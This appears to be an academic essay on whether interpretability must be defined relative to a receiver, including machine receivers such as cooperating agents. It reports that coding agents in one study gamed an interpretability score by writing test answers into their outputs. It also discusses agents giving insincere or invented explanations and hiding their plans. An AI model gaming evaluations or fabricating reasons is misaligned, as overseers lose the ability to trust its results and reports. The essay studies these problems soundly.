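At the courier firm, the van agent is both operator and executor, the drivers are decision-subjects, and an outside auditor would be an examiner. The van agent has to get vans to the right docks, while the auditor may want to know why a van spent the afternoon outside a school. Strings that cut the van agent's errors by 90% may not help the auditor at all.

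*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) aims at explanations that humans can understand, but it accepts part of this view. It holds that the best explanation depends on which concepts the interpreter already has and how they want to use it. Someone who wants to intervene crudely in a model needs less detail than someone who has to guarantee its performance.

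### Does training a network count as interpreting?

In distillation, engineers train one neural network, the student, on the output probabilities of another, the teacher. From the teacher's output for a picture of a handwritten 4, the student learns that the digit is a 4 and that it looks a little like a 9. Dhurandhar and colleagues count this as an interpretable procedure between two networks, even if nobody understands either network before or afterwards. Anyone who thinks interpretability involves human understanding is likely to think this refutes their framework.

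The listed example, defensive distillation, is an awkward one to argue over. Both networks are the same size, and the aim is to make the student harder to fool with subtly altered images. γ was 0.8, so the student lost less accuracy on such images than the original network did. But δ was 1.27, so error on ordinary images rose by about a quarter.

Elsewhere in *TIP*, Dhurandhar and colleagues compare the sender to a teacher whose pupil gets worse, and call such a teacher "interpretable but bad". This is hard to reconcile with their statement that an interpretable procedure has to improve the receiver's performance. If δ can be above 1 without limit, every procedure counts as interpretable for some value of δ, including one that scrambles the receiver's weights at random, which would change the receiver's behaviour without conveying anything. It is better to treat 1 as the cut-off, which means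 the distillation they list does not count as interpretation.

The objection still holds, because other distillations do help. At a chip factory, a neural network predicted how much metal an etching process had removed with 91.2% accuracy, but the engineer preferred decision trees. Distillation raised the tree's accuracy from 74.3% to 75.6%, a δ of 0.95. Dhurandhar and colleagues' own method, which gives more weight to training examples on which the complex model is confident, raised it to 77.1%, a δ of 0.89.

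Someone who holds the receiver-relative view can accept that the network is interpretable to the tree without accepting that it is interpretable to the engineer, just as a letter in Finnish can be readable to Finns but not to everyone.

A harder objection doesn't depend on whether the receiver is human. Engineers discarded one tree and built another from better training material, but neither tree received a message and worked out what it meant. The definition requires only that the old and new models belong to the same class, so it doesn't distinguish rebuilding a receiver from informing it. The difference matters for the van agent because, after training, it has to get the meaning of each new string from the string itself.

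The experiments on teachers support the idea that interpretability depends on both the teacher and the learner. Dhurandhar and colleagues trained five teacher networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and used each one's confidence scores to weight the training examples for a small network with about 8,000 parameters. The largest teacher, with 1.2 million parameters, made the fewest errors, but the small network improved most with a teacher that had about 50,000. That teacher's δ was 0.95, against 0.98 for the largest.

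The largest network was almost completely certain about roughly 98% of the examples, so nearly all of them got the same weight and the small network learned almost nothing new. The difference between the two teachers is small and depends on the method. As Dhurandhar and colleagues acknowledge, there may be better ways to get information out of the largest network.

Later work on distillation partly agrees. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) also finds that a given student has a best teacher size, beyond which the student gets worse. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the best teacher also depends on how much the student is trained. But *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026), which examines students trained on a teacher's written reasoning, finds that when one teacher is much better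 than another, its advantage generally outweighs any mismatch in size.

A poor δ may therefore be due to the method rather than the model. In 2017, Dhurandhar and colleagues called a complex model δ-interpretable if *some* procedure could reduce the receiver's error enough. Under this definition, a failed attempt never shows that a model is uninterpretable, because another procedure might work. The 2018 revision applies the term to the procedure and does not specify whether the complex model itself is interpretable.

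### Does doing better show understanding?

Dhurandhar and colleagues rely on performance because they do not assume that the receiver can tell an outside observer it has understood. Without such communication, they argue, the observer can see only whether the receiver performs differently, like a parent who judges a teacher by testing the child before and after the lessons. They add that even people can find out whether they understand a concept only by testing themselves on a relevant task.

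This is a decent argument for testing, but it doesn't settle which test to use, because a receiver can get better at a task without learning how the sender does it. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) distinguishes how closely a student matches its teacher's predictions from how well the student predicts new data. When teacher and student have the same design, the student often fails to match the teacher and does better on new data as a result. But with large models, where the student still lags well behind the teacher, a closer match goes with better performance.

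Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, found a similar split in language models. They distilled larger models into students with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 19 sets of reasoning and instruction-following tasks. The smallest students improved by up to 10% on average. In mathematics, however, there was no significant correlation between a student's accuracy and how often it gave the same answer as its teacher, and accurate students did not always reproduce the teacher's reasoning steps. Unlike the comparison of answers, the comparison of reasoning counted overlaps in wording, so a student that reasoned the same way in other words would have scored badly.

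The framework can accommodate this by making forward simulation the task, since a receiver that gets better at predicting the sender has probably learned something about it. One example in *TIP* already does this. A standard decision tree matched a random forest's diabetes predictions 85% of the time, and a tree extracted from the forest matched them 94% of the time, for a δ of 0.4. The paper lists the receiver as human, although the calculation compares two trees. Dhurandhar and colleagues also suggest testing a receiver, before and after it gets the information, with questions about what would happen if things were different. A student that has merely picked up good habits should do badly on those questions.

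*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a machine receiver in this way. It trains two models to predict another model's outputs, one with explanations and one without, and compares their scores. The trained models stand in for people, however, and the method relies on earlier findings that such scores correlate with human judgments of an explanation's usefulness.

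The choice of test cases matters as much as the choice of task. The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk was accurate on the hospital's own records. If a simple model were given its asthma rule, the simple model's error on those records would probably fall, and δ would be below 1. A doctor who saw the rule and refused to follow it would score worse. A robustness test could catch the problem if it included asthma patients who had not had the hospital's more aggressive treatment, but someone would have to suspect the rule to think of that test. Rejecting bad information improves a receiver's δ only if the test already contains the right answer.

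*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* places a value on human understanding that no task score can capture. That value is a reason for people in particular to keep up with increasingly powerful models, but someone could accept this reason and still use "interpretable" for machine receivers too.

### Models written for a machine to read

In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem of rebuilding the receiver. Their receiver is a language model that reads a printed description of a statistical model and answers questions about it without being retrained. For a simple linear model, the description is little more than an equation. The questions include what the model would predict for certain inputs, which input matters most, and what input would produce a given output. The share of correct answers is the statistical model's agent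 interpretability score.

They then had coding agents write new kinds of statistical model that would both score well on this measure and predict well. Ordinary linear regression scored 0.69, and TabPFN, a neural network that predicted far better, scored 0.17. One of the agents' models scored 0.71 and predicted nearly as well as TabPFN.

Singh and colleagues also tested these models in practice by giving them to four AI data analysts, which worked on 13 datasets for which experts had already written a reference analysis. The analysts' scores rose by 8% to 73%, and the strongest analyst gained the least. Pointing the analysts to existing packages of models made for human readers helped little or not at all. Another language model graded the analyses, which may have introduced some bias.

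Some of the coding agents cheated by writing the answers to the test questions into the descriptions. The researchers had withheld 157 of their 200 questions, and the agents that cheated scored much worse on those. Like other test scores, a receiver-relative score is easy to game if those being tested know the questions.

The successful descriptions are short, with few inputs, rounded numbers and shallow trees, much like what designers have long recommended for people. In some, the printed equation is also simplified, showing a single slope where the model computes something more precise. Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well their score reflects what people would understand. For now, it seems that similar descriptions may suit language models and people, though that could change as language models get better at reading long ones.

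### Information for a limited reader

All these tests give a percentage of errors or of correct answers. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a more general measure, in bits. Claude Shannon's information theory measures how much a message reduces uncertainty for a reader with unlimited computing power. For such a reader, an intercepted message in cipher is as informative as the plain text, because the reader can always break the cipher. Xu and colleagues replace this ideal reader with a set V of prediction methods that the actual reader is able to use. The information that a message X provides about some outcome Y is then

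I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

The first term is the uncertainty about Y that remains when the best method in V is used without the message, and the second is the uncertainty that remains when the best method in V is used with the message.

Suppose a van is equally likely to be due at any of four docks, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. If the van agent can identify the exact dock from a string, the string is worth 2 bits to that agent. It is worth 0 bits to a dispatcher who can only guess. Shannon's measure would give 2 bits in both cases.

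An English translation of the string gives the dispatcher, too, 2 bits of usable information. Processing a message can't add information in Shannon's sense, but it can add usable information, as in Xu and colleagues' example of decryption. If the dispatcher reads the code through a translation program, the translation is informative to the dispatcher but the strings still are not. If the dispatcher takes a course in the code, V changes and the strings become informative too. Anyone who uses the measure must therefore state how much help they have allowed, though the measure doesn't determine how much is fair.

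V plays the same role as the hypothesis class in δ-interpretability, with two practical differences. First, the measurement is in bits, which provide a common scale. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes this as the main strength of the approach. Second, the total can never be negative, because Xu and colleagues require that the reader always be able to ignore the message. In a single case, a reader may still do worse with the message than without it.

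V is much harder to write down for a person than for a program. *Observer-Usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric* (2025), which applies the measure to image quality, suggests that models of human observers could be built from perception experiments, eye-tracking data or experts' annotations. Until someone does this well, the measure is easier to use for the van agent than for the dispatcher.

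The measure also needs an outcome to predict. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines a related quantity, epiplexity, that doesn't need one. Epiplexity is the amount of structure that a reader with limited computing power can learn from data, leaving out whatever looks random to that reader. The output of a good pseudorandom number generator follows a fixed rule, but such a reader can't tell it from noise without the secret key. Finzi and colleagues therefore hold that the same object can be random to one observer and structured to another. Epiplexity would measure how much the van agent could learn from a year of strings, but not whether what it learned was useful for deliveries.

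Xu and colleagues' measure is the same for every receiver only if V contains every possible method of prediction, in which case the formula gives Shannon's information.

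## The view that interpretability needs no receiver in its definition

Logicians have a definition of interpretability that doesn't mention a reader. Alfred Tarski introduced it in 1953 for formal theories. A formal theory consists of axioms and the theorems that follow from them. A theory T is interpretable in a theory S if one can translate T's vocabulary into S's, keeping the logical structure of each sentence, so that S proves the translation of every theorem of T.

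A theory about vans might have one relation, "leaves before", and two axioms: no van leaves before itself, and if a leaves before b and b leaves before c, then a leaves before c. We can translate this theory into arithmetic by treating vans as whole numbers and "leaves before" as "is less than". Arithmetic proves both translated axioms, so it also proves the translation of anything that follows from them. The theory of vans is therefore interpretable in arithmetic.

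Translating "leaves before" as "is different from" would not work, because a translation must satisfy every axiom. No number differs from itself, so the first axiom holds. But the second fails, because 1 differs from 2 and 2 differs from 1, while 1 does not differ from 1.

Under Tarski's definition, one theory can be interpretable in another without anyone understanding either, and a program can check the proofs. But the target theory has to be specified. If any target would do, every theory would be interpretable, because each one translates into itself word for word. The target doesn't have to be simpler than the original theory. Arithmetic, for example, is far richer than two axioms about vans. Graziani and colleagues mention that a translation may lead to a simplified space where the theory is easier to understand, which is a good reason to translate it but isn't part of Tarski's definition.

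### What a network has in place of theorems

A trained network has no axioms, so someone has to decide which facts about it a translation must preserve. The obvious candidates are facts about behaviour, meaning which output the network gives for each input. A table of every input and its output would preserve all of these facts, and so would a second network that reached the same outputs by a different method. Neither would preserve the original network's working principles, which the roundtable's definition for AI also covers.

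In practice, researchers rarely get an exact match even on behaviour. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, describe how one can replace a network f with a more understandable function g whose outputs are close to f's. One measure of closeness is the squared difference between the two, added up over all inputs:

∫ (f(x) − g(x))² dx

They point out that similarity depends on which features one compares. Mice may resemble humans in how they respond to a drug, but not in verbal ability.

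Allowing approximate translations makes the test less strict, but it also creates three problems. The first is that errors can accumulate. Exact translations can be chained, so if T is interpretable in S and S in U, then T is interpretable in U. But if one model agrees with the network on 95% of inputs, and a second model agrees with the first on 95%, the second may agree with the network on only 90%. The second problem is that high average agreement can hide errors concentrated in one group. A simple model could match a network on 99% of pneumonia patients and still disagree with it on every patient with asthma, if asthma is rare enough. The third is that several approximations can fit the same observations equally well while giving different explanations of the network, which is why Graziani and colleagues call the results of interpretability methods "severely underspecified".

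Logic also has a looser notion, weak interpretability, but it still requires the translation of every theorem to be consistent with S. For a network, by contrast, someone has to choose how much error to accept and on which inputs, and the sensible choice depends on what the translation is for.

### How hard the questions are to answer

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, avoid translation and ask how much computing it takes to answer questions about a model's decisions. In their example, a journal's software has rejected a paper. The author might ask for the smallest change that would get the paper accepted, such as better motivation and two fewer formulas. Another question is what would be a sufficient reason for the decision, meaning a few features, such as more than ten pages in a font smaller than 11 points, that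 guarantee rejection whatever the rest of the paper is like. A third is how often the software accepts papers with a given feature.

Barceló and colleagues compare classes of models with yes/no inputs and a yes/no output. They call one class more interpretable than another, with respect to a question, if the question belongs to an easier complexity class for the first than for the second. Complexity classes sort problems by how fast the work of solving them grows as the model gets larger.

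They studied three kinds of model. A free binary decision diagram is like a decision tree whose branches may rejoin, and it tests each feature at most once along any path. A perceptron adds up weighted inputs and outputs yes if the total reaches a threshold. A multilayer perceptron is a neural network with additional layers between input and output.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
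|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features reverse the decision? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do some k or fewer features guarantee the decision? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Do these particular features guarantee it? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| With some features fixed, how many inputs get a yes? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

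Polynomial time means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, such as its square. Nobody knows a method that fast for the other entries, and most researchers believe none exists, though they have no proof. They also believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones, and #P-complete problems are harder still.

Suppose the courier firm uses a perceptron to decide whether to send a van out at once. An urgent parcel adds 3 points, a free dock adds 2, a waiting driver adds 2, and rain subtracts 1. The van goes if the total is at least 4. On a dry day with an urgent parcel, a free dock and a waiting driver, the total is 7. If the parcel were not urgent, the total would be 4 and the van would still go. If the dock were also occupied, the total would be 2, so two changes reverse the decision. An urgent parcel and a free dock are also a sufficient reason to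 send the van, because together they add 5 points and rain can subtract only 1. Because each feature contributes separately, we can find both the changes that reverse a decision and a sufficient reason for it by sorting the features by their effect on the total.

Sorting doesn't help count the combinations that send the van out. There are seven among the 16 possible here, but with 100 features there would be 2¹⁰⁰ combinations to go through. Counting is easy with decision trees, because their branches divide the inputs into separate groups that can be counted and added up. But finding a tree's smallest sufficient reason means finding the fewest features that block every branch leading to the opposite answer, which is NP-complete.

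So whether perceptrons or decision diagrams rank higher depends on the question. Multilayer perceptrons never rank above either. They tie with perceptrons on exact counting, but under the usual assumptions only the perceptron's count is easy to approximate.

These complexity classes can't separate shallow networks from deep ones, because the questions are already hard for networks with only a few layers. Barceló and colleagues use a finer classification and limit the number of digits in each weight to show that networks with 6 layers are more interpretable than networks with 36 on the smallest-change question. This result rests on another unproved assumption and does not separate 6 layers from 7.

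The definition includes no reader, but Barceló and colleagues judge it partly by whether it agrees with common beliefs about which models are interpretable. They do not claim that it is the right definition. It also differs from human understanding, since a computer can quickly answer counting questions about a decision tree with a million branches, but no person could follow the tree. The results concern the worst case in a whole class of models, so they don't show that questions about any particular network are hard to answer. They are easy to answer for a network with four binary inputs, because one can try all 16 combinations.

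Other papers have continued this work, including *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) on combinations of models and *Additive Models Explained* (2025) on models that add up separate contributions.

### Explanation without understanding

Erasmus and colleagues think that much of the confusion about interpretability comes from conflating explanation with understanding. One of their examples is a network that classifies mammograms by breast density. An image's classification can be deduced from a list of all the network's weights, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the image goes to the most probable class. On a standard philosophical account, this deduction is an explanation, no matter how long the list is.

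Proponents of this view argue that an explanation is still an explanation when it becomes more complex. For example, a magnet explains why a steel ball rolls across a table. Adding the friction, the initial distance and several more laws makes the explanation harder to understand, but it still entails the ball's movement. Understanding, however, depends partly on the person, so an engineer may understand an explanation that a radiologist doesn't.

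For Erasmus and colleagues, interpretation means moving from one explanation to a more understandable one. The new explanation may replace a variable v with "radiologically white tissue". It may cover fewer cases. For example, if a network computes the absolute value of a number, one can explain its behaviour on positive inputs by saying that it returns the number unchanged. Or the new explanation may reach the same conclusion from the same premises by a shorter deduction.

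Some philosophers object that an explanation has to suit its audience. Erasmus and colleagues reply that people must be able to explain something to understand it, but that being able to explain it isn't enough. They accept that their view counts many bad explanations as explanations. For example, a full list of the van agent's weights would explain why it rerouted a van but wouldn't help the dispatcher understand why.

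Their account therefore supports only half of the receiver-free view. Something can be an explanation regardless of any reader, but interpreting it requires a new explanation that is more understandable to someone. A measure such as length is an imperfect substitute for "more understandable", because a very short proof can be harder to follow than a long one. Zerilli (2022) also treats interpretability as a property of explanations, not systems.

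### Usefulness to engineers

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, doubts that the definition matters much. In 2015, a Google image service labelled photos of Black people as gorillas, and his post *EIS II* imagines two researchers studying the error. Alice works out in great detail which neurons and weights are involved, but when someone edits the network according to her hypothesis, it starts labelling gorillas as humans. Bob knows nothing about neural networks, but he notices that the training data contains few Black people. Retraining on more representative data mostly fixes the problem.

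Casper concludes that interpretability tools are interchangeable with other ways to describe, test or debug a model. In his view, a test score can be as good an insight as a diagram of neurons, and engineers should judge both by whether they help to design, develop or deploy models. An earlier draft of the post defined an interpretability tool as one that improved predictions or descriptions of some new fact about a system, no matter who was predicting, but he then stopped caring about any particular definition.

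The parable shows that Bob's method can win, but not how often. Casper's test is sensible for choosing between methods, but it doesn't decide whether a system is interpretable. If the van agent kept parking outside a school, Bob might find that its training had never included a school and add one. That would be a good repair, but the agents' code would be as opaque as before. The test also has a receiver, the engineers whose goals determine what counts as useful.

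### Definitions based on symmetry

*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model is interpretable if it satisfies four symmetries. A symmetry is a change that leaves something else the same, as turning a circle leaves its shape the same.

Inference equivariance is the closest to Tarski's idea. It requires the same result whether one translates the model's input into the user's terms and lets the user predict the output, or lets the model produce its output and then translates that. Concept-closure invariance requires that translations preserve meaning, so "black" may become "noir" but not "un". Structural invariance requires that the model be of a kind the user can reason about. Suppose a model answers yes when exactly one of two switches is on. The model is interpretable to a researcher who can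 add a correction for the case where both are on, but not to a student who can think only in weighted sums, because a weighted sum cannot represent this rule.

All three refer to a user. Barbiero and colleagues consider this a strength because it answers the complaint that no mathematical definition can allow for differences between users and tasks.

Only information invariance has no user in it. It requires a summary Z, much more compact than the input X, that keeps everything relevant to the output Y:

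I(Y; X | Z) = 0

This condition means that anyone who knows Z learns nothing more about Y from X. The courier agents' code could easily meet it. If the warehouse affects the van's route only through the string, the string has kept everything relevant to the route, though it may have dropped much else. The code would still be unreadable to everyone at the firm, so the condition is too weak to define interpretability by itself.

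*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) highlights a use of symmetry that depends less on the user. If two internal descriptions of a model are transformations of each other and produce the same behaviour, an explanation that differs between them reflects the interpreter's choice of description. For example, renumbering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, does not change what the network does, so an explanation that changes with the numbering is partly a product of the numbering.

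The paper also warns that symmetries chosen for people may create a streetlight effect, in which researchers look only where they can already see. Structure that affects a model's behaviour but fits no human concept would then go unnoticed. This is a good reason not to build human vocabulary into every definition. The paper also objects that the symmetry approach doesn't yet explain how breaking a symmetry makes existing methods fail.

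### Whether a receiver comes back

Each of these definitions leaves something for its user to fill in. Tarski's definition needs a target theory. Barceló and colleagues' definition needs a list of questions, and they chose ones that a disappointed author might ask. The warehouse agent might instead ask what the van agent will do if a parcel is late. Their definition also needs a limit on computing, because with unlimited time every question in the table can be answered by trying every input. The target theory looks a lot like a reader's knowledge, the questions like the reader's interests, and the limit like the reader's patience.

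But one can state all three without mentioning anyone's psychology. A definition of solubility has to mention a solvent, because salt dissolves in water and not in oil, but it doesn't have to mention a chemist. In the same way, a system could be interpretable in a given language, for given questions, within a given number of steps. Barceló and colleagues' theorems hold whether or not anyone asks the questions, and a verdict of this kind would not change when the dispatcher left the firm. *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (2021), by some of the same researchers, studies formal languages for this purpose.

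In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero and colleagues come close to this view, although they start with a receiver, which they call the "target entity". They describe it by its vocabulary, the meanings it gives to words and its computational limits. They compare changing these premises to changing Euclid's postulates, which gives a different but still consistent geometry.

The reply works, but it makes this view nearly the same as the receiver-relative one. A language, a set of questions and a limit on computing together describe a possible receiver, much as the hypothesis class and the task do in δ-interpretability. The remaining difference is in method, since one can prove things about a described receiver but has to test an actual one. Anyone who accepts the reply must also give up the simplest form of the view, that a system is either interpretable or not, with nothing further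 to specify.

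## The case for interpretability between cooperating agents

In *Not just for humans* (2020), Omicini argues that agents should be able to explain themselves to other agents as well as to people. His main example is a system that supports legal decisions. Some of its agents are deep-learning models trained on legal databases, and others apply logic to a symbolic version of the law. He argues that these agents need to understand one another because together they have to produce a proposal, or a list of well-reasoned alternatives, before a person sees anything.

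Suppose a worker claims unfair dismissal. The precedent agent, a neural network trained on past judgments, predicts that the claim will succeed. The statute agent applies the written law and concludes that it will fail, because the worker filed it a week after the deadline. The judge expects a single proposal from the two agents.

### Why conclusions may not be enough

Agent communication languages, in use since the 1990s, already let the two agents exchange messages by giving them a common syntax and a common ontology, an agreed set of things and relations they can refer to. Their designers drew on John Searle's theory of speech acts, which treats speaking as a kind of action, so each message is labelled with the act it performs, such as informing or requesting. The precedent agent can inform the statute agent that the claim will succeed, and the statute agent can process the message without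 knowing anything about neural networks. Other techniques let agents negotiate or back their statements with arguments. Omicini thinks the legal agents need more, because none of these techniques deals directly with whether they can understand each other's reasoning.

His argument concerns open systems, which agents from different makers can join and leave. He assumes that agents are generally opaque. The precedent agent's prediction is computed from millions of numbers that the statute agent can't interpret, so the statute agent can't work out the reasons on its own.

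An agent also cannot assume that its partner is sincere. The agent communication language ARCOL relied on the assumption that agents assert only what they believe. Omicini considers this impractical in a real open system, where the precedent agent might belong to the employer's lawyers.

The remaining premise is that trust and reputation help little, because they hardly work in open, changing systems and don't scale easily. A newcomer has no record, and an old agent's record may mean little after retraining. If each of 1,000 agents kept its own record of all the others, there would be 999,000 records. But a shared register would need only 1,000, and online marketplaces manage ratings for far more sellers than that. Omicini offers no evidence for this premise, which is the weakest of the three.

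Omicini concludes that agents should share their cognitive processes as well as their knowledge, which would in principle let them understand each other as deeply as an open system allows. The paper, which he calls preliminary, contains no experiments.

The premise about sincerity is a problem for this conclusion, because a precedent agent that might send a false prediction might also send a false account of how it got there. Sharing reasons helps only because it gives the receiver more to check. The receiver can't check "The claim will succeed" until the judge rules. But if the agent adds "because the worker was in hospital when the deadline passed, and courts accept late claims in such cases", the receiver can check those reasons today against the medical records and past judgments. A dishonest agent could still choose a true and persuasive reason that played no part in its prediction,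 but it would find it harder to invent one.

### Explanation as a change of representation

Omicini takes his account of explanation from the theory of mathematics teaching. People can work with a mathematical concept only through signs that represent it, and teachers explain the concept by moving between representations. A teacher might draw the equation x² + y² = 25 as a circle with a radius of 5. This is a conversion, because it moves from algebra to geometry. Rewriting the equation in polar coordinates as r = 5 is what Omicini calls a treatment, because it stays within algebra.

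For him, an explanation is a change of this kind made by the explainer. It neither requires nor ensures that the receiver understands. A textbook contains explanations even though its author has never met the readers and can assume only a general level of education. Erasmus and colleagues similarly separate explanation from understanding. This separation is useful to engineers, who can specify what an agent must send without first settling what counts as understanding in the receiving agent.

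Taken literally, though, the definition is very broad. It would count rewriting the precedent agent's weights in binary as an explanation, since that changes their representation, but no one would call it one. Omicini rules this out by adding that an explanation aims to make interpretation easier, which means the explainer must have at least a rough idea of who will do the interpreting.

Omicini proposes that engineers build "explanation-ready agents", each with a module that puts the agent's reasoning and results into symbols and can rework those symbols into one or more explanations. This is easy for the statute agent, whose reasoning is already symbolic. The precedent agent needs a translation from numbers into rules, which the module could get wrong without anyone noticing. He observes that people who want to share an intuition often make up a rational account of it. An agent built on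 that model might do the same, and the definition of explanation doesn't require the account to be faithful.

### A receiver in the formulas

Ciatto, Schumacher and colleagues, in *Agent-Based Explanations in AI*, a 2020 paper that Omicini co-wrote, add the receiver and a check on faithfulness. To interpret an object X, in their framework, is to assign it a subjective meaning. The one who does so is an agent A, which may be a person or a program. The object's degree of interpretability for that agent is a number between 0 and 1:

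I_A(X) ∈ [0, 1]

The number is higher when A needs less effort, computational or cognitive, to understand X. Explaining means producing a new object X′ from X that is easier for some agent to interpret:

E(X) = X′, with I_A(X′) > I_A(X)

The agent in this formula does not have to be the one receiving the explanation. Ciatto and colleagues note that an explainer may produce something clearer to itself but not to its partner.

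When the object is a model M, the explanation is another model M′ that does the same job. It has to meet two conditions on a chosen set of cases, Z. It is δ-admissible if the two models perform almost alike there:

Δf(M(Z), M′(Z)) < δ

And it is ε-clear to agent A if M′ has a representation R′ that is sufficiently easier for A to interpret than the original representation R:

I_A(R′) − I_A(R) > ε

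This δ is a limit on disagreement and has nothing to do with the δ in Dhurandhar and colleagues' framework.

The usual example is a neural network and a decision tree extracted from it. For the legal agents, M would be the precedent agent's network and M′ a list of rules. If the rules and the network gave different verdicts on 6 of 200 past claims, or 3%, the list would be admissible with δ set at 5%. A very long list could still be clear to the statute agent but not to the judge.

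Ciatto and colleagues accept that I_A may be impossible to observe, and say they need it only to rank objects from less to more interpretable. But their condition for clarity requires one object to be more interpretable than another *by more than ε*, and a ranking doesn't show the size of a difference, just as finishing positions in a race don't show the gaps in seconds. The condition would be meaningful only if someone measured the receiver's effort in a real unit, such as computing time.

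The condition for admissibility is easier to apply, but it only compares outputs, so it can't show that the rules and the network produce them for the same reasons. Even this comparison requires running the network on many cases, which its owner may not allow in an open system.

Ciatto and colleagues also sketch a procedure for reaching mutual understanding in groups of software agents, with or without people. Either side can begin. The explainer offers a different representation of its model, or a simpler model, and the receiver gives feedback. The receiver may ask for more detail on one part or for a completely new explanation. The statute agent might accept the rule about hospital stays but ask how long a stay has to be. If the explainer has already given the finest detail it has, it reports that it has nothing to add, and the attempt fails.

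### What the partner gains

Weller (2017), in *Challenges for Transparency*, suggested a way to test such an exchange without looking inside the receiver. The paper, written for a workshop on human interpretability, is mostly about people, but its last part argues that researchers should also help machines understand each other. Weller hopes for agents that form flexible, general concepts and pass them on efficiently. He thinks it would be very desirable for people to understand these concepts too. But some may be too complex for people to grasp easily, so he thinks it may be easier to start with communication between machines.

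He judges an explanation by how much agent B improves at a task, or a range of tasks, after receiving *limited* information from agent A. He compares this to telling a beginner at chess to try to control the centre. Seeing whether the beginner then plays better is far easier than measuring the beginner's inner understanding.

This is close to δ-interpretability and has the same weakness: a receiver may improve without learning how the sender reasons. Weller adds the limit on information. Suppose the statute agent decides 100 old cases and gets 70 right. With no limit, the precedent agent could send the outcomes of all 100, and the statute agent would score perfectly without learning anything it could use on the next case. If the precedent agent can send only one sentence, the rule about hospital stays might raise the score to 80 and would also apply to new cases. Weller leaves the size of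 the limit open and notes that what is useful depends on prior knowledge.

*Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 workshop paper by Woodgate, Collins and colleagues, builds on this proposal. It defines interpretability as a relation between an observer, its observations and the object it wants to understand. The object is interpretable to the extent that the observations reduce the observer's uncertainty about it or improve the observer's predictions. An explanation is useful if it is truthful and has either of these effects. Comparing the receiver's inferences with and without the explanation measures its usefulness.

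Woodgate and colleagues treat agents and people separately because the two need interpretability for different reasons. Agents need it to predict one another, so that they can coordinate and reach their goals. If the statute agent expects its partner to follow the written deadline and the partner keeps ignoring it, the mismatch indicates a lack of interpretability. People need it partly for the same purpose, but also to keep control over what agents do on their behalf, which Woodgate and colleagues tie to human autonomy and dignity. On this account, interpretability can be an end in itself for people but is only a means between agents, so two agents that could reach their goals without interpreting each other would have no need to.

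Woodgate and colleagues also point out that agents with conflicting goals may hide their plans or encourage partners to misread them. Even true information can do harm, as in Weller's example of a traffic network where every driver loses time after learning of an extra road. The case for interpretability between agents is therefore strongest when they share a goal, as the legal agents are supposed to.

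The definition relies heavily on prediction, which is not always enough. The statute agent might notice that the precedent agent nearly always backs workers in claims against large companies. It could then predict its partner's verdicts very well without knowing whether to accept them.

### A protocol for agents that predict and explain

In *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain*, Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023) judge intelligibility by how agents respond to each other. Their protocol, PXP, has two agents discuss one case at a time. Each agent can make a prediction, explain it and learn from what the other sends. It can also decide whether two predictions match and whether two explanations agree.

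An agent opens with a message labelled INIT, which normally contains its prediction and explanation. The other agent compares these with its own, and the result determines the label on its reply:

| | Explanations agree | Explanations disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions match | RATIFY | REVISE or REFUTE |
| Predictions differ | REVISE or REFUTE | REJECT |

When there are two options, the agent first tries to learn from its partner's message. If it now agrees with the partner on both prediction and explanation, it sends REVISE; otherwise, it sends REFUTE. Every reply includes the sender's current prediction and explanation. Either agent can end the session with TERM.

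A session is one-way intelligible for an agent if that agent sends at least one RATIFY or REVISE and never sends REJECT. It is two-way intelligible if this holds for both agents.

Suppose the legal agents move on to another dismissal and both predict that the worker will win. The precedent agent opens the session and explains that the employer is a large company. The statute agent made its prediction because the employer gave no written notice. Since the explanations differ despite the matching predictions, and the statute agent can't derive its partner's reason from the law, it sends REFUTE with its own reason. The precedent agent retrains, now relies on the missing notice, and sends REVISE. The statute agent replies with RATIFY and the session ends. Each has sent one of the labels that count and neither has sent REJECT, so the session is two-way intelligible.

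The exchange was worthwhile even though the agents agreed on the verdict from the start. If they had compared only verdicts, they would have given the judge a proposal supported by a bad reason.

The protocol does worse with the late claim, where the agents disagree about both the outcome and the reason. The statute agent must send REJECT, and the session counts as intelligible to neither agent. Yet a lawyer can reject an opponent's conclusion and argument because she understands them. Baskar and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with REFUTE. If an agent refutes a mathematical proof and ends the session, one can't tell from the label alone whether it found a faulty step or couldn't follow the proof. They chose not to count such sessions as intelligible.

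That choice makes a large difference in one of their own cases. A radiologist assessed a program's explanations for 30 chest X-rays from a study of Covid-19. In Baskar and colleagues' reading, the radiologist ratified 17, refuted 11 and rejected 2. By the protocol's definition, 17 exchanges were intelligible to the radiologist. But under one of the axioms at the start of the paper, a machine's explanation is also intelligible to a person who refutes it, which raises the number to 28. The higher figure seems closer to the truth, since in one refutation the radiologist named the exact lung feature the program had missed.

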